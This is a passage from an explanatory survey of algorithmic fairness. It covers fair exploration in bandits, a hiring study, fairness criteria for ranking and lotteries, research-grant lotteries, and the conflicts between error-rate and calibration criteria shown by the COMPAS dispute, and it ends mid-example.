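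This can make learning extremely slow. For example, a firm might move along a row of 20 positions, where moving right advances it by one and moving left returns it to the start. Every position gives a reward of 0.5, except that the last might give 1. If the last also gives 0.5, both moves are equally good, so a fair algorithm has to choose between them at random until it knows the last position's reward. It reaches the end only after 19 moves to the right in a row, which takes about a million moves on average. An algorithm without this fairness rule could get there in 19 moves.

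Jabbari and colleagues consider two ways to relax the rule. The first lets a worse choice have a slightly higher chance of being picked than a better one, but learning still takes exponential time. The second forbids favouring a worse choice only when it is substantially worse. The algorithm may then favour either of two nearly equal choices, so its learning time grows polynomially with the number of positions.

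But the time still grows exponentially with how far ahead the firm looks. With two choices, the lower bound on the time is proportional to 2^(1/(1 − γ)), where γ is the weight on next round's reward relative to this round's. The exponent is 10 if γ is 0.9 and 100 if γ is 0.99, so even the relaxed rule is practical only for fairly short horizons.

### Exploration in hiring

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, estimated what exploration would do at a large American company, using 88,666 applications for its business and data analysis jobs between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their online applications, and about one in ten interviews led to a hire. An applicant has merit here if the firm would hire them after an interview and they would accept.

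The researchers trained two algorithms on the applicants interviewed in 2016 and 2017, then had them choose among the 39,947 people who applied later. One algorithm picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other was a version of UCB, which added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance + 1.96 × distinctiveness.

Distinctiveness is high for applicants whose features are rare in the training data. Neither algorithm had diversity as a goal, and both selected as many people as the recruiters had. After every 100 applicants, the researchers updated each algorithm with the available results of its choices.

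| | Recruiters | Prediction only | With exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired, among those selected | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Black or Hispanic | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women | 34% | 41% | 38% |

Both algorithms chose people who were much more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose. The prediction-only algorithm more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those chosen, while the algorithm with exploration more than doubled it. The five-point difference in hiring rates suggests that exploration lowered the hiring rate in the short term. But the prediction-only algorithm's results seemed to worsen over time, and by the end the two had almost the same hiring rate.

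The algorithms' hiring rates are estimates because many of the people they chose were never interviewed, a problem known as selective labels. Li and colleagues inferred these people's results from those of interviewed applicants with similar features. This would overstate the algorithms' success if recruiters had rejected applicants for weaknesses that the data did not record. However, recruiters never met the applicants and saw little beyond the recorded information. The firm also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the people strict recruiters selected were no more likely to be hired than the people lenient recruiters selected.

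Another check was limited to borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they had a lenient recruiter. The firm hired 8.5% of those with high exploration scores and 6.3% of those with low ones. The gap is in the same direction as before, but it is smaller than its standard error.

The study gives weaker evidence about who would do the job well. Managers' hiring decisions can be biased, and only 180 of the people hired had usable performance ratings. Among those 180, the exploration score had no clear relation to getting a top rating. Those who resembled the recruiters' usual choices were less likely to get a top rating, so there is no sign that recruiters were passing over applicants who were likely to be hired in order to find better workers.

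Removing race, ethnicity and sex from the exploring algorithm's inputs reduced the Black and Hispanic share from 24% to 14%, which was still above the recruiters' share. It also slightly lowered the hiring rate. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Most applicants were Asian, so without this common trait in the inputs, Asian applicants' other features made them look more distinctive.

Li and colleagues also tried the prediction-only algorithm with a quota that matched the applicant pool. Its hiring rate fell to about 10%. Applicants arrived continuously, and the quota required selecting about the same number of Black and Hispanic applicants from each batch, whether or not it contained strong candidates.

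Neither algorithm showed clear learning over the 16 months of data. To test learning directly, the researchers ran a simulation in which Black applicants' chances of being hired rose steadily during 2018. The exploring algorithm detected the rise much sooner, because the other one selected too few Black applicants to learn much about it. In simulations where a minority group's chances fell, the exploring algorithm sharply reduced its selections from that group.

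### Who pays for exploration

Joseph and colleagues' rule forbids the kind of algorithm that increased diversity in this study. The algorithm can rank an applicant with a 20% predicted chance of being hired above one with a 25% chance if the first is unusual enough, which is an expected-merit reversal. The applicant with the better prospects loses an interview so that the firm can learn something that may help other people later.

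Jabbari and colleagues warn that excusing unfairness during learning can leave the people who apply then badly mistreated, especially if the learning never ends. Allowing only a small share of unfair decisions would not solve the problem, because those decisions could all fall on the same small group. Under UCB, the share of rounds with unfair decisions shrinks over time, but the total number of people passed over for someone less qualified can still become large.

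The main reply is that refusing to explore harms present candidates too. In the lending example, the lender turns away every new applicant from a group based on ten old loans, even though 80% of the group would repay. Exploration would give some of these applicants loans now and also help later ones. In the hiring study, exploration did better than the firm's own recruiters, so the firm could have adopted it without losing quality.

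This reply does not fully answer the applicant with a 25% chance, who would have done better under the prediction-only algorithm. FairBandits would be easier to justify, since it favours nobody without good evidence. But it also disadvantages present candidates. In the example with four options, C gets as many loans as A even though A is clearly better. In the hiring study, when the initial model compared a person who was later hired with one who wasn't, it ranked the hired person higher only 64% of the time. With such weak predictions, most applicants' intervals would probably overlap, and the firm would have to hand out interviews largely by lottery for a long time.

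A firm could limit the harm to any one applicant by exploring only among people with similar prospects, an idea similar to Jabbari and colleagues' relaxed rule. For instance, it could let an unusual applicant outrank another only if their predicted chances are within five percentage points. The firm could then still choose an applicant with a 20% chance over one with a 25% chance, but not one with 10% over one with 40%. However, if the firm's records badly underestimate a group, the limit could also stop it from ever discovering the error.

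## Sharing chances according to the evidence

When a firm cannot tell which applicants are better, it may have to choose some of them by lot, but their odds need not be equal. For two candidates, Singh and colleagues' axiom bases each one's chance of getting the job on the probability that they are the better worker. Their rule for rankings, φ-fairness, extends the same principle to every place on a longer list.

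### Chances of a high place

For each candidate *x* and each number of places *k*, the rule compares two probabilities. One is the probability, given the evidence, that *x* is among the *k* candidates with the most merit. The other is the probability that the decision maker ranks *x* among the top *k*. A way of ranking is φ-fair if, for every candidate and every *k*,

P(*x* ranked in the top *k*) ≥ φ × P(*x* in the top *k* by merit).

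A policymaker can set φ anywhere from 0, which requires nothing, to 1, which requires full fairness.

The applicant with the 3.8 average had a 48.5% chance of being the better worker. If φ is 0.5, the employer must give that applicant at least a 24% chance of the job. Always hiring the other applicant satisfies the rule only if φ is 0. Ranking by expected merit also breaks the rule for any higher φ whenever the evidence leaves real doubt, because it puts the candidates in one fixed order. Someone who just misses the top ten has no chance of a top-ten place, even if they have a 49% chance of belonging there.

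Full fairness leaves the decision maker no freedom. With ten places, the candidates' chances of belonging in the top ten add up to ten, so giving everyone at least that chance of a place uses up all the places. If φ is 0.8, the rule uses up eight places on average, and the decision maker can use the other two to favour whoever looks best.

### Drawing merits by lot

A computer can produce a fully fair ranking in two steps, by drawing one possible merit for every candidate from the posterior merit distribution and then ranking the candidates by these drawn merits. Someone with a 30% chance of belonging in the top ten is ranked there in 30% of draws, so nobody has to calculate that chance beforehand. The draw also accounts for links between candidates, such as a leniently graded class that two of them took. Singh and colleagues call the method Thompson sampling, after a bandit algorithm that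 chooses each option with the probability that it is the best.

A decision maker who wants only partial fairness can mix two methods, ranking by drawn merits with probability φ and by expected merit otherwise. The mixture is φ-fair, but it usually costs more than necessary. Singh and colleagues find the cheapest φ-fair policy with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Let *p(x, j)* be the chance that candidate *x* gets position *j*, and let *wⱼ* be the importance of that position to the decision maker. The program chooses the chances that maximise

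Σ *p(x, j)* × *wⱼ* × (expected merit of *x*),

provided that they satisfy φ-fairness, that every candidate gets one position and that every position gets one candidate. A second procedure turns the resulting table of chances into a lottery over complete rankings. The whole calculation is practical for several hundred candidates.

### An example with three candidates

Suppose A certainly has a merit of 1, while B and C each have an independent 50% chance of a merit of 1 and otherwise have a merit of 0. The first two positions are equally valuable to the decision maker, and the third has no value. Ties in merit are broken at random.

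The decision maker does best by always putting A in the top two, along with either B or C. One such policy puts A in first place half the time and treats B and C alike. The table compares each candidate's chances under this policy with their chances of deserving the position.

| | First by merit | First in the ranking | Top two by merit | Top two in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14/24 | 12/24 | 22/24 | 24/24 |
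| B | 5/24 | 6/24 | 13/24 | 12/24 |
| C | 5/24 | 6/24 | 13/24 | 12/24 |

The biggest shortfall is A's chance of first place, which is 6/7 of what it should be, so the policy is 6/7-fair. Putting A first slightly more often, in 7 out of 13 rankings, raises this to 12/13 and still keeps A in the top two every time, so the decision maker gets most of the way to full fairness without losing anything.

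The last step to full fairness lowers the average total merit in the top two from 1.5 to about 1.46. It requires leaving A out of the top two in one ranking out of 12, because B and C might both have a merit of 1 and win the tie with A.

Mixing the draw with the fixed order A, B, C is less efficient than the linear program, which achieves 6/7-fairness with no loss. With mixing, C reaches the top two only through the draw, so the decision maker has to use the draw six times out of seven to be 6/7-fair. This gives up most of the 0.04 lost under full fairness.

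### What fairness cost in two tests

Singh and colleagues first used MovieLens, a dataset of 100,000 film ratings, to measure how much sharing chances this way makes rankings less useful. They defined a film's merit as its average rating across all users and estimated it from a random tenth of the ratings, which left the estimates quite uncertain. They then ranked random sets of 40 films for each of 18 genres.

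They scored the rankings with a standard measure that gives more weight to films near the top and equals 100% for a perfect order. Moving from the best ranking to a fully fair one lowered the score by less than one percentage point, and by at most 2% in the most extreme settings they tried. The linear program reduced the loss further, especially when φ was high.

The loss is more significant than it sounds, because even a poor ranking scores high on this measure. If the films' average ratings follow a bell curve around 3.3 stars with a standard deviation of half a star, a random order of 40 films would score about 94%. One percentage point would then be about a sixth of the difference between a random order and a perfect one. Singh and colleagues note that the industry considers a 2% drop substantial.

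The second test involved real users. The researchers built a system that recommended papers from KDD 2020, an online data mining conference, to its participants. It estimated relevance mainly by comparing the words in each paper with those in the user's own publications. Some papers scored low for everyone, but reviewers had accepted them, so somebody presumably wanted to read them. The researchers therefore treated these papers' relevance as especially uncertain.

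Of the 923 people who signed up, 461 used the system. Of these, 213 were randomly assigned to an ordinary ranking by estimated relevance and 248 to a ranking by randomly drawn relevance.

| | Ordinary ranking | Fair ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of exposure among papers (Gini coefficient) | 0.330 | 0.300 |
| Pages of recommendations viewed per user | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Abstracts read per user | 3.7 | 2.7 |
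| Papers added to calendar per user | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| PDFs opened per user | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bookmarks per user | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The fair ranking roughly halved the number of papers with the least exposure. Its users read 28% fewer abstracts on average, and 41% of them read at least one, compared with 43% of users of the ordinary ranking. The margin of error for the difference in those shares runs from a fall of 11 percentage points to a rise of 7. None of the differences in engagement was statistically significant, but a sample this small could easily miss a real loss. The experiment therefore rules out a collapse in engagement but not a moderate decline. It also could not show whether the extra exposure went to papers that deserved it, because nobody knew how relevant each paper really was to each user.

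### Chances in proportion to results

*Calibrated fairness* applies a similar idea to repeated choices. Joseph and colleagues' rule forbids favouring a worse option, but Liu, Radanovic and colleagues (2017) object in *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits* that it still lets a lender always choose a group that is only slightly better, or choose at random when one group is far better. Liu and colleagues instead require the chance of choosing an option to equal the probability that it would give the best result in that round.

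In their example, one option always pays 1, while another pays 2 with 40% probability and nothing otherwise. The first pays more on average (1 versus 0.8), so Joseph and colleagues' rule lets the decision maker choose it every time. Calibrated fairness requires choosing the first option 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time, which lowers the average payment to 0.92.

If merit means an option's average reward, φ-fairness eventually allows the decision maker to choose the best option every time, because more data make the averages clear. Calibrated fairness still requires a lottery, because individual results remain unpredictable. Suppose 80% of borrowers in one group repay and 50% in another. With ties broken at random, a lender who knows these rates exactly must still choose the second group 35% of the time. Overall repayment is then about 70%, compared with 80% if the lender always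 chose the first group.

No algorithm can meet this standard exactly while it is still learning. Liu and colleagues therefore add up how far each option's chance falls short in every round and call the total *fairness regret*. Their algorithm first tries every option enough times, then draws a possible repayment rate and a possible result for each option and chooses the option with the best result. Its fairness regret grows at most in proportion to (*kT*)^(2/3) for *k* options and *T* rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. With a thousand times as many rounds, the guaranteed limit on the average shortfall per round is about a tenth as large.

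Several of the same researchers asked the public about such rules in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2019). They described two people who each wanted a $50,000 loan when only $50,000 was available. Participants rated three ways to allocate the money: all to the person with the higher repayment rate, half to each, or in proportion to their repayment rates. The pairs of rates were 55% and 50%, 70% and 40%, 90% and 10%, and 100% and 20%.

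The 200 Americans in the first study rated the proportional split fairer than the equal split for every pair. They also rated it fairer than giving everything to the better borrower for the two closer pairs, but the difference was not significant for the other two. They rated the equal split fairer than giving everything to the better borrower only when the rates were 55% and 50%.

A second study, with 1,800 participants, added the borrowers' race. Participants still rated the proportional split fairest overall. But for the two pairs with the largest gaps, they rated giving everything to the better borrower as fairer than equal shares only if that borrower was Black. Saxena and colleagues read this as some support for affirmative action.

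The survey does not show that people want lotteries, because participants divided money, and the proportional split gave everyone some of it. A 64% chance of a whole loan may feel different from 64% of the money, and most jobs and university places cannot be shared. Participants also judged particular splits rather than the definitions behind them, and some of the splits fit more than one definition.

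### Equal chances for qualified people in each group

A lottery that sets every candidate's chances according to the evidence can still disadvantage qualified members of one group. Rastogi and Joachims developed Equal-Opportunity Ranking for cases of disparate uncertainty, where a model's predictions are more certain for one group than for another. For every *k*, it requires the top *k* places to include, on average, the same share of each group's qualified candidates.

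In one of their examples, doctors are looking for people eligible for a medical trial. Group A has 17 people with extensive test results, and group B has eight with few. The model predicts four eligible people in each group, but it can identify them much better in group A. The table shows how many eligible people the doctors can expect among the first four they examine. The gap is the difference between the groups in the share of their four eligible people expected to be among those first four.

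| Ranking | Eligible from A | Eligible from B | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By probability of being eligible | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 | 83 points |
| In proportion to group size | 2.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 50 points |
| Equal-Opportunity Ranking | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 15 points |

The procedure sorts each group by probability of being eligible. At each step, it compares the top remaining person from each group and adds the one who leaves the smaller gap. In the example, it starts with someone from group B who has a 60% chance, because adding the top person from group A, at 90%, would create a larger gap. It then alternates between the groups. The gap is rarely exactly zero, because the procedure can only add whole people.

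Ranking by drawn merits does worse by this standard, with a gap of 29 points in a typical draw. To see why, suppose that in a simpler version of the example, the tests establish with certainty that four people in group A are eligible and 13 are not, while each of the eight people in group B has a 50% chance of being eligible. Every draw marks the same four people in group A as eligible, along with an average of four people in group B. The first four examinations therefore go to about two people from each group. Both people from group A are eligible, but on average only one of the two from group B is.

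Eligible people then have a 52% chance of an examination in group A and a 24% chance in group B. The draw is still perfectly φ-fair because each person's chance matches the probability that they belong in the top four. But eligible people in group B share their group's chances with ineligible people who look just like them.

Equal-Opportunity Ranking would give every eligible person about a 33% chance of being examined by moving examinations to group B. In four examinations, the doctors would then find 2.7 eligible people on average, compared with 3.0 under the draw and 4 if they took people from group A first. They would also examine people with a 50% chance of being eligible ahead of people who are certainly eligible. These are expected-merit reversals in who gets an examination, not in who joins the trial.

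In 100 simulations with very unequal uncertainty by Rastogi and Joachims, the gaps at every position in the ranking added up to 1.07 for their method, 11.77 for drawn merits and 15.41 for ranking by probability. Bad luck in a single draw raises a lottery's total, and even a purely random order scored 5.96. But their method also found qualified people sooner than drawn merits did. In US census data, it again came close to an equal share of qualified people from each group, when checked against people's actual incomes.

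The method keeps the order of the probabilities within each group, so it does not help a candidate who ranks just below another member of the same group. It also relies on probabilities that are calibrated for each group and on reviewers who recognise every qualified person.

### When a score for each candidate is not enough

Equal-Opportunity Ranking adds each person based on the list so far. Most ranking systems instead score each candidate independently of the others. Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026) prove in *Scoring Is Not Enough* that ranking by such scores can miss the best available balance between usefulness and fairness, even with unlimited data.

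The measure of unfairness compares how much attention each group's candidates receive, weighted by merit. Suppose everyone is equally qualified, the two sexes are equally common overall, and the first three positions attract attention worth 1, 0.6 and 0.4. In a list of two men and one woman, putting the woman first gives each sex a total of 1. In a list of two women and one man, the man has to come first. A score that always puts the same sex first therefore equalizes attention in only one of the two lists.

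Adding random noise to each score does not solve the problem, because the noise does not depend on the rest of the list either. In simulated lists of eight, ranking by the best scores fell well short of the best possible orders, which were found by checking every order. A search that built each list step by step, keeping the four most promising versions, came much closer.

The proof concerns attention to groups, and it means that a regulator who wants balance between groups in every list cannot always get it by asking a firm to adjust its scores. The proof does not extend to φ-fairness, which a decision maker can satisfy completely by drawing merits and sorting people by them.

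A lottery that represents each group properly on average can still produce a page of ten results with very few women. The number of people from a group typically differs from its average by about √*k* for *k* positions, or about three on a page of ten. *Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* (Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2023) presents a lottery that preserves each candidate's guaranteed chances and also meets the group requirement in every ranking. In tests, its rankings were at most 6% less useful than those from existing methods.

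### Lotteries for research grants

Research funders already use lotteries. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) traces the practice to New Zealand's Health Research Council, which adopted a partial lottery in 2013. Many funders set a minimum standard and draw at random from all the proposals that meet it. The draw can reject an outstanding proposal and fund a barely acceptable one.

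The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a more careful method. It estimates each proposal's quality with a margin of error and draws a provisional funding line at the last proposal it can afford. It funds proposals that are clearly above the line, rejects those clearly below it and holds an equal-odds lottery among the rest.

Goldberg and colleagues prove that a funder with a complete probability model never needs a lottery to get the best expected results. A lottery's expected result is an average over the choices it could produce, so it cannot be higher than the expected result of the best choice. Such a funder needs another reason to draw lots, such as fairness to applicants. The reason Goldberg and colleagues give is that funders often have no trustworthy probabilities.

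Their method, MERIT, needs only a range of possible quality for each proposal, such as its lowest and highest review scores. If two ranges overlap, either proposal might be better. If one range lies entirely above another, the first proposal is better. MERIT then sets each proposal's odds of funding to maximise the expected number of truly top proposals funded under the least favourable order that the ranges allow. It also guarantees that a proposal is never rejected in favour of one whose range lies entirely below its own, which rules out the clearest reversals.

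Suppose four proposals have these ranges:

| Proposal | Range | Chance with one grant | Chance with two grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7–9 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4–8 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3–6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 3–6 | 0 | 1/3 |

With one grant, only proposals 1 and 2 could be the best, so each gets a 50% chance. With two grants, proposal 1 is certainly in the top two, but any of the others could be the other one. Funding proposals 1 and 2 guarantees only one correct choice. Funding proposal 1 and choosing the other by a lottery with equal chances among the rest guarantees an average of 1.33 correct choices, whatever the true order.

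Funding an extra grant can lower a proposal's chance. In the example, Proposal 2's chance falls from a half to a third when the funder can afford one more grant. Goldberg and colleagues prove that no method can always avoid such drops and still give the best worst-case result. The Swiss rule has the same flaw. In the foundation's 2020 data, increasing the number of grants from 89 to 90 would have cut some proposals' chances from 75% to 52%.

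In simulated reviews with a standard model of reviewer error, MERIT funded about as many top proposals as the Swiss rule. In the worst case, it chose up to 19 percentage points more of the top proposals than the Swiss rule. This second comparison favours MERIT because MERIT optimises for the worst case.

The number of candidates in the lottery depends heavily on how the funder sets the ranges. With ranges from the Swiss foundation's own statistical model, MERIT would have sent only 3.4% of the foundation's 353 proposals to a lottery. For 11,520 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, the share was 24% to 34%, depending on which of three methods produced the ranges.

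### Fair before the draw, unfair after it

If two equally good candidates toss a coin for a job, they have equal chances, but only one gets the job. Singh and colleagues accept this unequal outcome as an objection to using chance in one-off decisions. When a shop randomly varies its ranking of the same products thousands of times a day, each product ends up with about its fair share of high places, but a rejected job applicant may never get another chance.

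They reply that the alternatives are no better. When there are more qualified candidates than places, someone has to lose, and a strict ranking by grades gives that person no chance at all. A practical worry is that outsiders can check the odds of a lottery held every day, but can hardly tell whether an employer really held one for a single job. The Swiss foundation addresses this by drawing proposals from a glass jar in public.

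The philosopher John Broome gives a deeper reason for lotteries. According to Sharadin's summary in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (2016), Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When people compete for one indivisible thing, a weighted lottery can substitute for proportional shares. If two patients need the only available bed and their claims have strengths of 60 and 40, the patient with the weaker claim should have a 40% chance of getting it. The patient who loses gets no bed, but the hospital has still given their claim some weight.

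This supports lotteries in general more than it supports φ-fairness. Broome's lottery applies even when everyone knows exactly how strong the claims are. In that case, φ-fairness always gives the bed to the patient with the stronger claim, because it uses a lottery only to deal with uncertainty. Broome's theory is closer to the proportional split that people preferred in the loan survey. It also concerns claims, which are duties owed to a particular person. A sick patient may well have a claim to treatment, but it is less clear that an employer owes a job to whoever would do it best.

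Critics of Broome argue that a chance of something is a poor substitute for the thing itself, so a lottery should count only once the outcome is as fair as possible. When merit is uncertain, this view supports always choosing the candidate who is more likely to be better, because that leads to fewer reversals. In the earlier example with 100 pairs, the lottery raised the number of reversals from 20 to 32.

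Even Broome's supporters need to consider more than fairness when allocating a good. *Treating Broome Fairly* stresses that fairness, for Broome, is only about how people fare relative to one another, so if several people have equal claims, giving the good to none of them is perfectly fair. Anyone who would rather hold the lottery than leave the bed empty also cares about results, and can reasonably ask how much fairness to give up for better ones. Setting φ below 1 is one way to make that tradeoff explicit.

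### Rare talent and hidden disasters

φ-fairness depends only on who is better, not by how much, which is why the risky candidate described earlier could get at most a 1% chance. The same blindness can favour dangerous candidates. Suppose one surgeon is certainly competent, and another has a 60% chance of being slightly better and a 40% chance of being much worse. A fully fair hospital would have to hire the second surgeon 60% of the time.

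Singh and colleagues prove that changing the scale of merit, for example by counting a scientific discovery as a million points instead of a hundred, leaves everyone's chances the same because the order of merits stays the same. They therefore reply that a funder who wants discoveries should define merit as the probability of producing one.

But this reply may justify too much. If merit is the funder's estimate of that probability, the funder knows it exactly, and φ-fairness lets the funder choose the highest estimate every time. By the same reasoning, an employer could define merit as expected performance and never hold a lottery. The reply works better if merit is a fact about the project that the funder can only guess at, such as how sound its central idea is. The funder would then use a lottery, with odds that depend on how well it can judge ideas.

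### Who chooses the probabilities

Every chance in φ-fairness comes from the posterior merit distribution, so a biased distribution leads to a biased lottery. Singh and colleagues think that debates about bias should focus on this distribution. For example, an admissions officer may believe that tutors raise rich applicants' test scores without raising their ability. The officer could quietly subtract some points, or could state how ability is likely to vary among people with a given score and family income. If the officer states this, others can dispute it directly.

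Kirkpatrick and Eastwood raise a similar problem for Broome, arguing that it is almost impossible to calculate the right weights for a lottery. They conclude that fairness does not require satisfying claims proportionally. For φ-fairness, the difficulty is smallest when the evidence is weak, and errors matter more when a model makes confident predictions. Whether the correlation between grades and performance is .21 or .40, the applicant with the 3.9 average should get between 51% and 53% of the chance.

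Full fairness also gives decision makers a reason to improve their evidence. Suppose a job site can recommend one person. A majority candidate has a known merit of 1. One of ten minority candidates has a merit of 1.1 and the others have none, but the site doesn't know who has the 1.1. A site that maximizes expected merit recommends the majority candidate, so it would gain only 0.1 by learning who that is. A fully fair site has to pick one of the ten at random, for an average merit of 0.11, so it would gain 0.99. Singh and colleagues give a general version of this example but have not proved that fairness always strengthens the incentive.

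In the meantime, full fairness would make nine out of ten recommendations in the example useless. A site in that position might be tempted to exaggerate its certainty, because it would need no lottery if it were certain who is best. An auditor could check whether candidates with a stated 30% chance of belonging in the top ten turn out to belong there 30% of the time. In hiring, that check is harder because the employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. A lottery helps a little, because the employer hires some people a fixed ranking would have rejected and then sees how they perform.

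## Equal error rates, calibration and equal selection rates

φ-fairness and most of the earlier rules compare one candidate with another. Regulators and auditors usually compare groups instead, because a group's average results are much easier to estimate than one person's merit. They might check whether a bank lends to men and women equally often, or whether it wrongly refuses reliable borrowers of both sexes equally often. A system can pass such checks while many people lose places to candidates with less merit, and changing a system to pass them can create new reversals.

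### What each criterion compares

Four criteria dominate the debate. For two groups, A and B, they require the following:

- Demographic parity: P(accepted | A) = P(accepted | B). The selection rates are equal.
- Equal opportunity: P(accepted | qualified, A) = P(accepted | qualified, B). The true positive rates are equal.
- Equalized odds: the same, and also P(accepted | unqualified, A) = P(accepted | unqualified, B), so that the false positive rates are equal too.
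- Calibration within groups: P(qualified | score *s*, A) = P(qualified | score *s*, B) = *s*. The scores are calibrated in both groups.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds because they saw two serious flaws in demographic parity. First, a college could satisfy demographic parity by admitting its best male applicants and filling the women's places at random, which could happen without malice if it had little data about women. Second, if 60% of men and 40% of women are qualified, a college that admitted exactly the qualified applicants would violate demographic parity. Demographic parity therefore suits people who believe that the groups do not differ in merit, or that a decision should not pass on existing differences. It is the only one of the four criteria that needs no record of merit.

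Equal opportunity and equalized odds always allow a decision maker to accept exactly the qualified candidates. But both rely on merit being binary and correctly recorded in the labels. Neither distinguishes between qualified people in the same group. If a college has 100 qualified male applicants and 100 qualified female applicants, it can satisfy both criteria by admitting the 60 best men and 60 of the qualified women chosen by lot. Equal opportunity also places no restrictions on decisions about unqualified candidates, so the college could admit half of the unqualified women and none of the unqualified men.

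Calibration is a property of scores rather than decisions, and a calibrated score can be much more informative about one group than about another. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, imagine a malicious official who wants to release every white defendant. In both races, 20% of defendants would reoffend. The official uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores all information about white defendants and gives each a risk of 20%. All these scores are calibrated, yet with a cut-off of 30% for everyone, the official detains some Black defendants and no white ones. Missing data can have the same effect without malice, as at the college in Rastogi and Joachims' example, whose reviewers never reached the minority applicants.

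Among pairs of a qualified person from group A and an unqualified person from group B, the share reversed is A's false negative rate times B's false positive rate. Equalized odds requires both rates to be the same in both groups, so realised reversals between the groups are equally common in each direction, but it does not limit how common they are.

### Why the criteria conflict

A classifier's positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of accepted candidates who are qualified. Predictive parity means that PPV is equal across groups, and it is the counterpart of calibration for yes/no decisions.

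Take a group of *N* candidates, of whom a share *p* is qualified. This share is the group's base rate. Writing FNR and FPR for the false negative and false positive rates, the classifier accepts *pN*(1 − FNR) qualified people and (1 − *p*)*N* × FPR unqualified people. By the definition of PPV, the ratio of unqualified to qualified people among those accepted is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two ratios equal and solving for the false positive rate gives the equation that Chouldechova (2017) derives in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

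FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose 2,000 people apply from each group, and half of group A and a fifth of group B are qualified. A classifier with a PPV of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in both groups then gives these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
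|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 1,000 | 400 |
| Qualified and accepted | 700 | 280 |
| Unqualified | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 175 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

As a result, qualified members of group B suffer more reversals than qualified members of group A. When an unqualified member of A is paired with a qualified member of B, the unqualified one gets in ahead of the qualified one in 5.3% of pairs. With the groups swapped, this happens in only 1.3% of pairs.

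Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score for qualified people in both groups, and the same for unqualified people. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

To see why, let *x* be the average score of a group's qualified members and *y* the average score of its unqualified members. Calibrated scores add up to the number of qualified people, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*. This rearranges to

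*y*/(1 − *x*) = *p*/(1 − *p*).

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, *p* must be the same too. The exception is perfect prediction (*x* = 1 and *y* = 0), which makes the left side 0/0.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that the three conditions can hold even approximately only when the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result applies to human judges as much as to algorithms. Even when base rates are equal, a score that meets all three conditions may not be useful, since giving everyone the base rate as their score would meet them.

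### The dispute over COMPAS

Using records from Broward County, Florida, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. In this debate, the "positive" class is reoffending, so a false positive is someone rated high-risk who does not reoffend.

The records cover 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. Chouldechova's analysis of them implies false positive rates of about 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge explains only part of this gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants before the adjustment, and 1.7 times as high after it.

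Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both races. Other researchers found that the scores were calibrated. For example, Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that among defendants who scored 7 out of 10, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants reoffended.

Both sides' figures were correct. In the records, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so a tool with equal PPVs had to have unequal error rates. Chouldechova calculates that lowering the Black false positive rate to the white one, while keeping the PPVs equal, would mean rating about 70% of Black reoffenders as low-risk. In at least some cases, she would rather give up equal PPVs, for instance by using a different cut-off for each race.

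If merit means not reoffending, the unequal error rates caused more reversals against Black defendants than against white defendants. White reoffenders got a low-risk rating almost half the time. So when a Black defendant who did not reoffend was paired with a white defendant who did, the Black defendant got the worse rating in about 21% of pairs. With the races exchanged, the share was 6% or 7%.

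Still, a gap in false positive rates does not prove that a tool holds one race to a stricter standard. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that two groups with the same average risk and the same cut-off can have different false positive rates if one group's risks are more spread out, so that more of its members lie far above the cut-off.

*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) also objects that requiring equal false positive rates can hurt the group it is meant to protect when a high score brings help instead of punishment. With calibrated scores, equal false positive rates require a higher cut-off for the group with the higher base rate. In Broward County, this would mean fewer detentions of Black defendants. But if the county instead paid a cash benefit to everyone at high risk, the higher cut-off would make the benefit harder for Black defendants to get.

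### Separate cut-offs and new reversals

Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the most useful rule with equal selection rates, or with equal false positive rates, generally needs a separate cut-off for each group. Without either requirement, the most useful rule applies one cut-off to everyone. Hardt and colleagues also use separate cut-offs to achieve equal opportunity.

Suppose a lender has calibrated scores for 400 applicants, with 100 reliable borrowers in each group:

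| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 55 |
| 55% | 20 | 0 |
| 45% | 0 | 80 |
| 20% | 45 | 100 |

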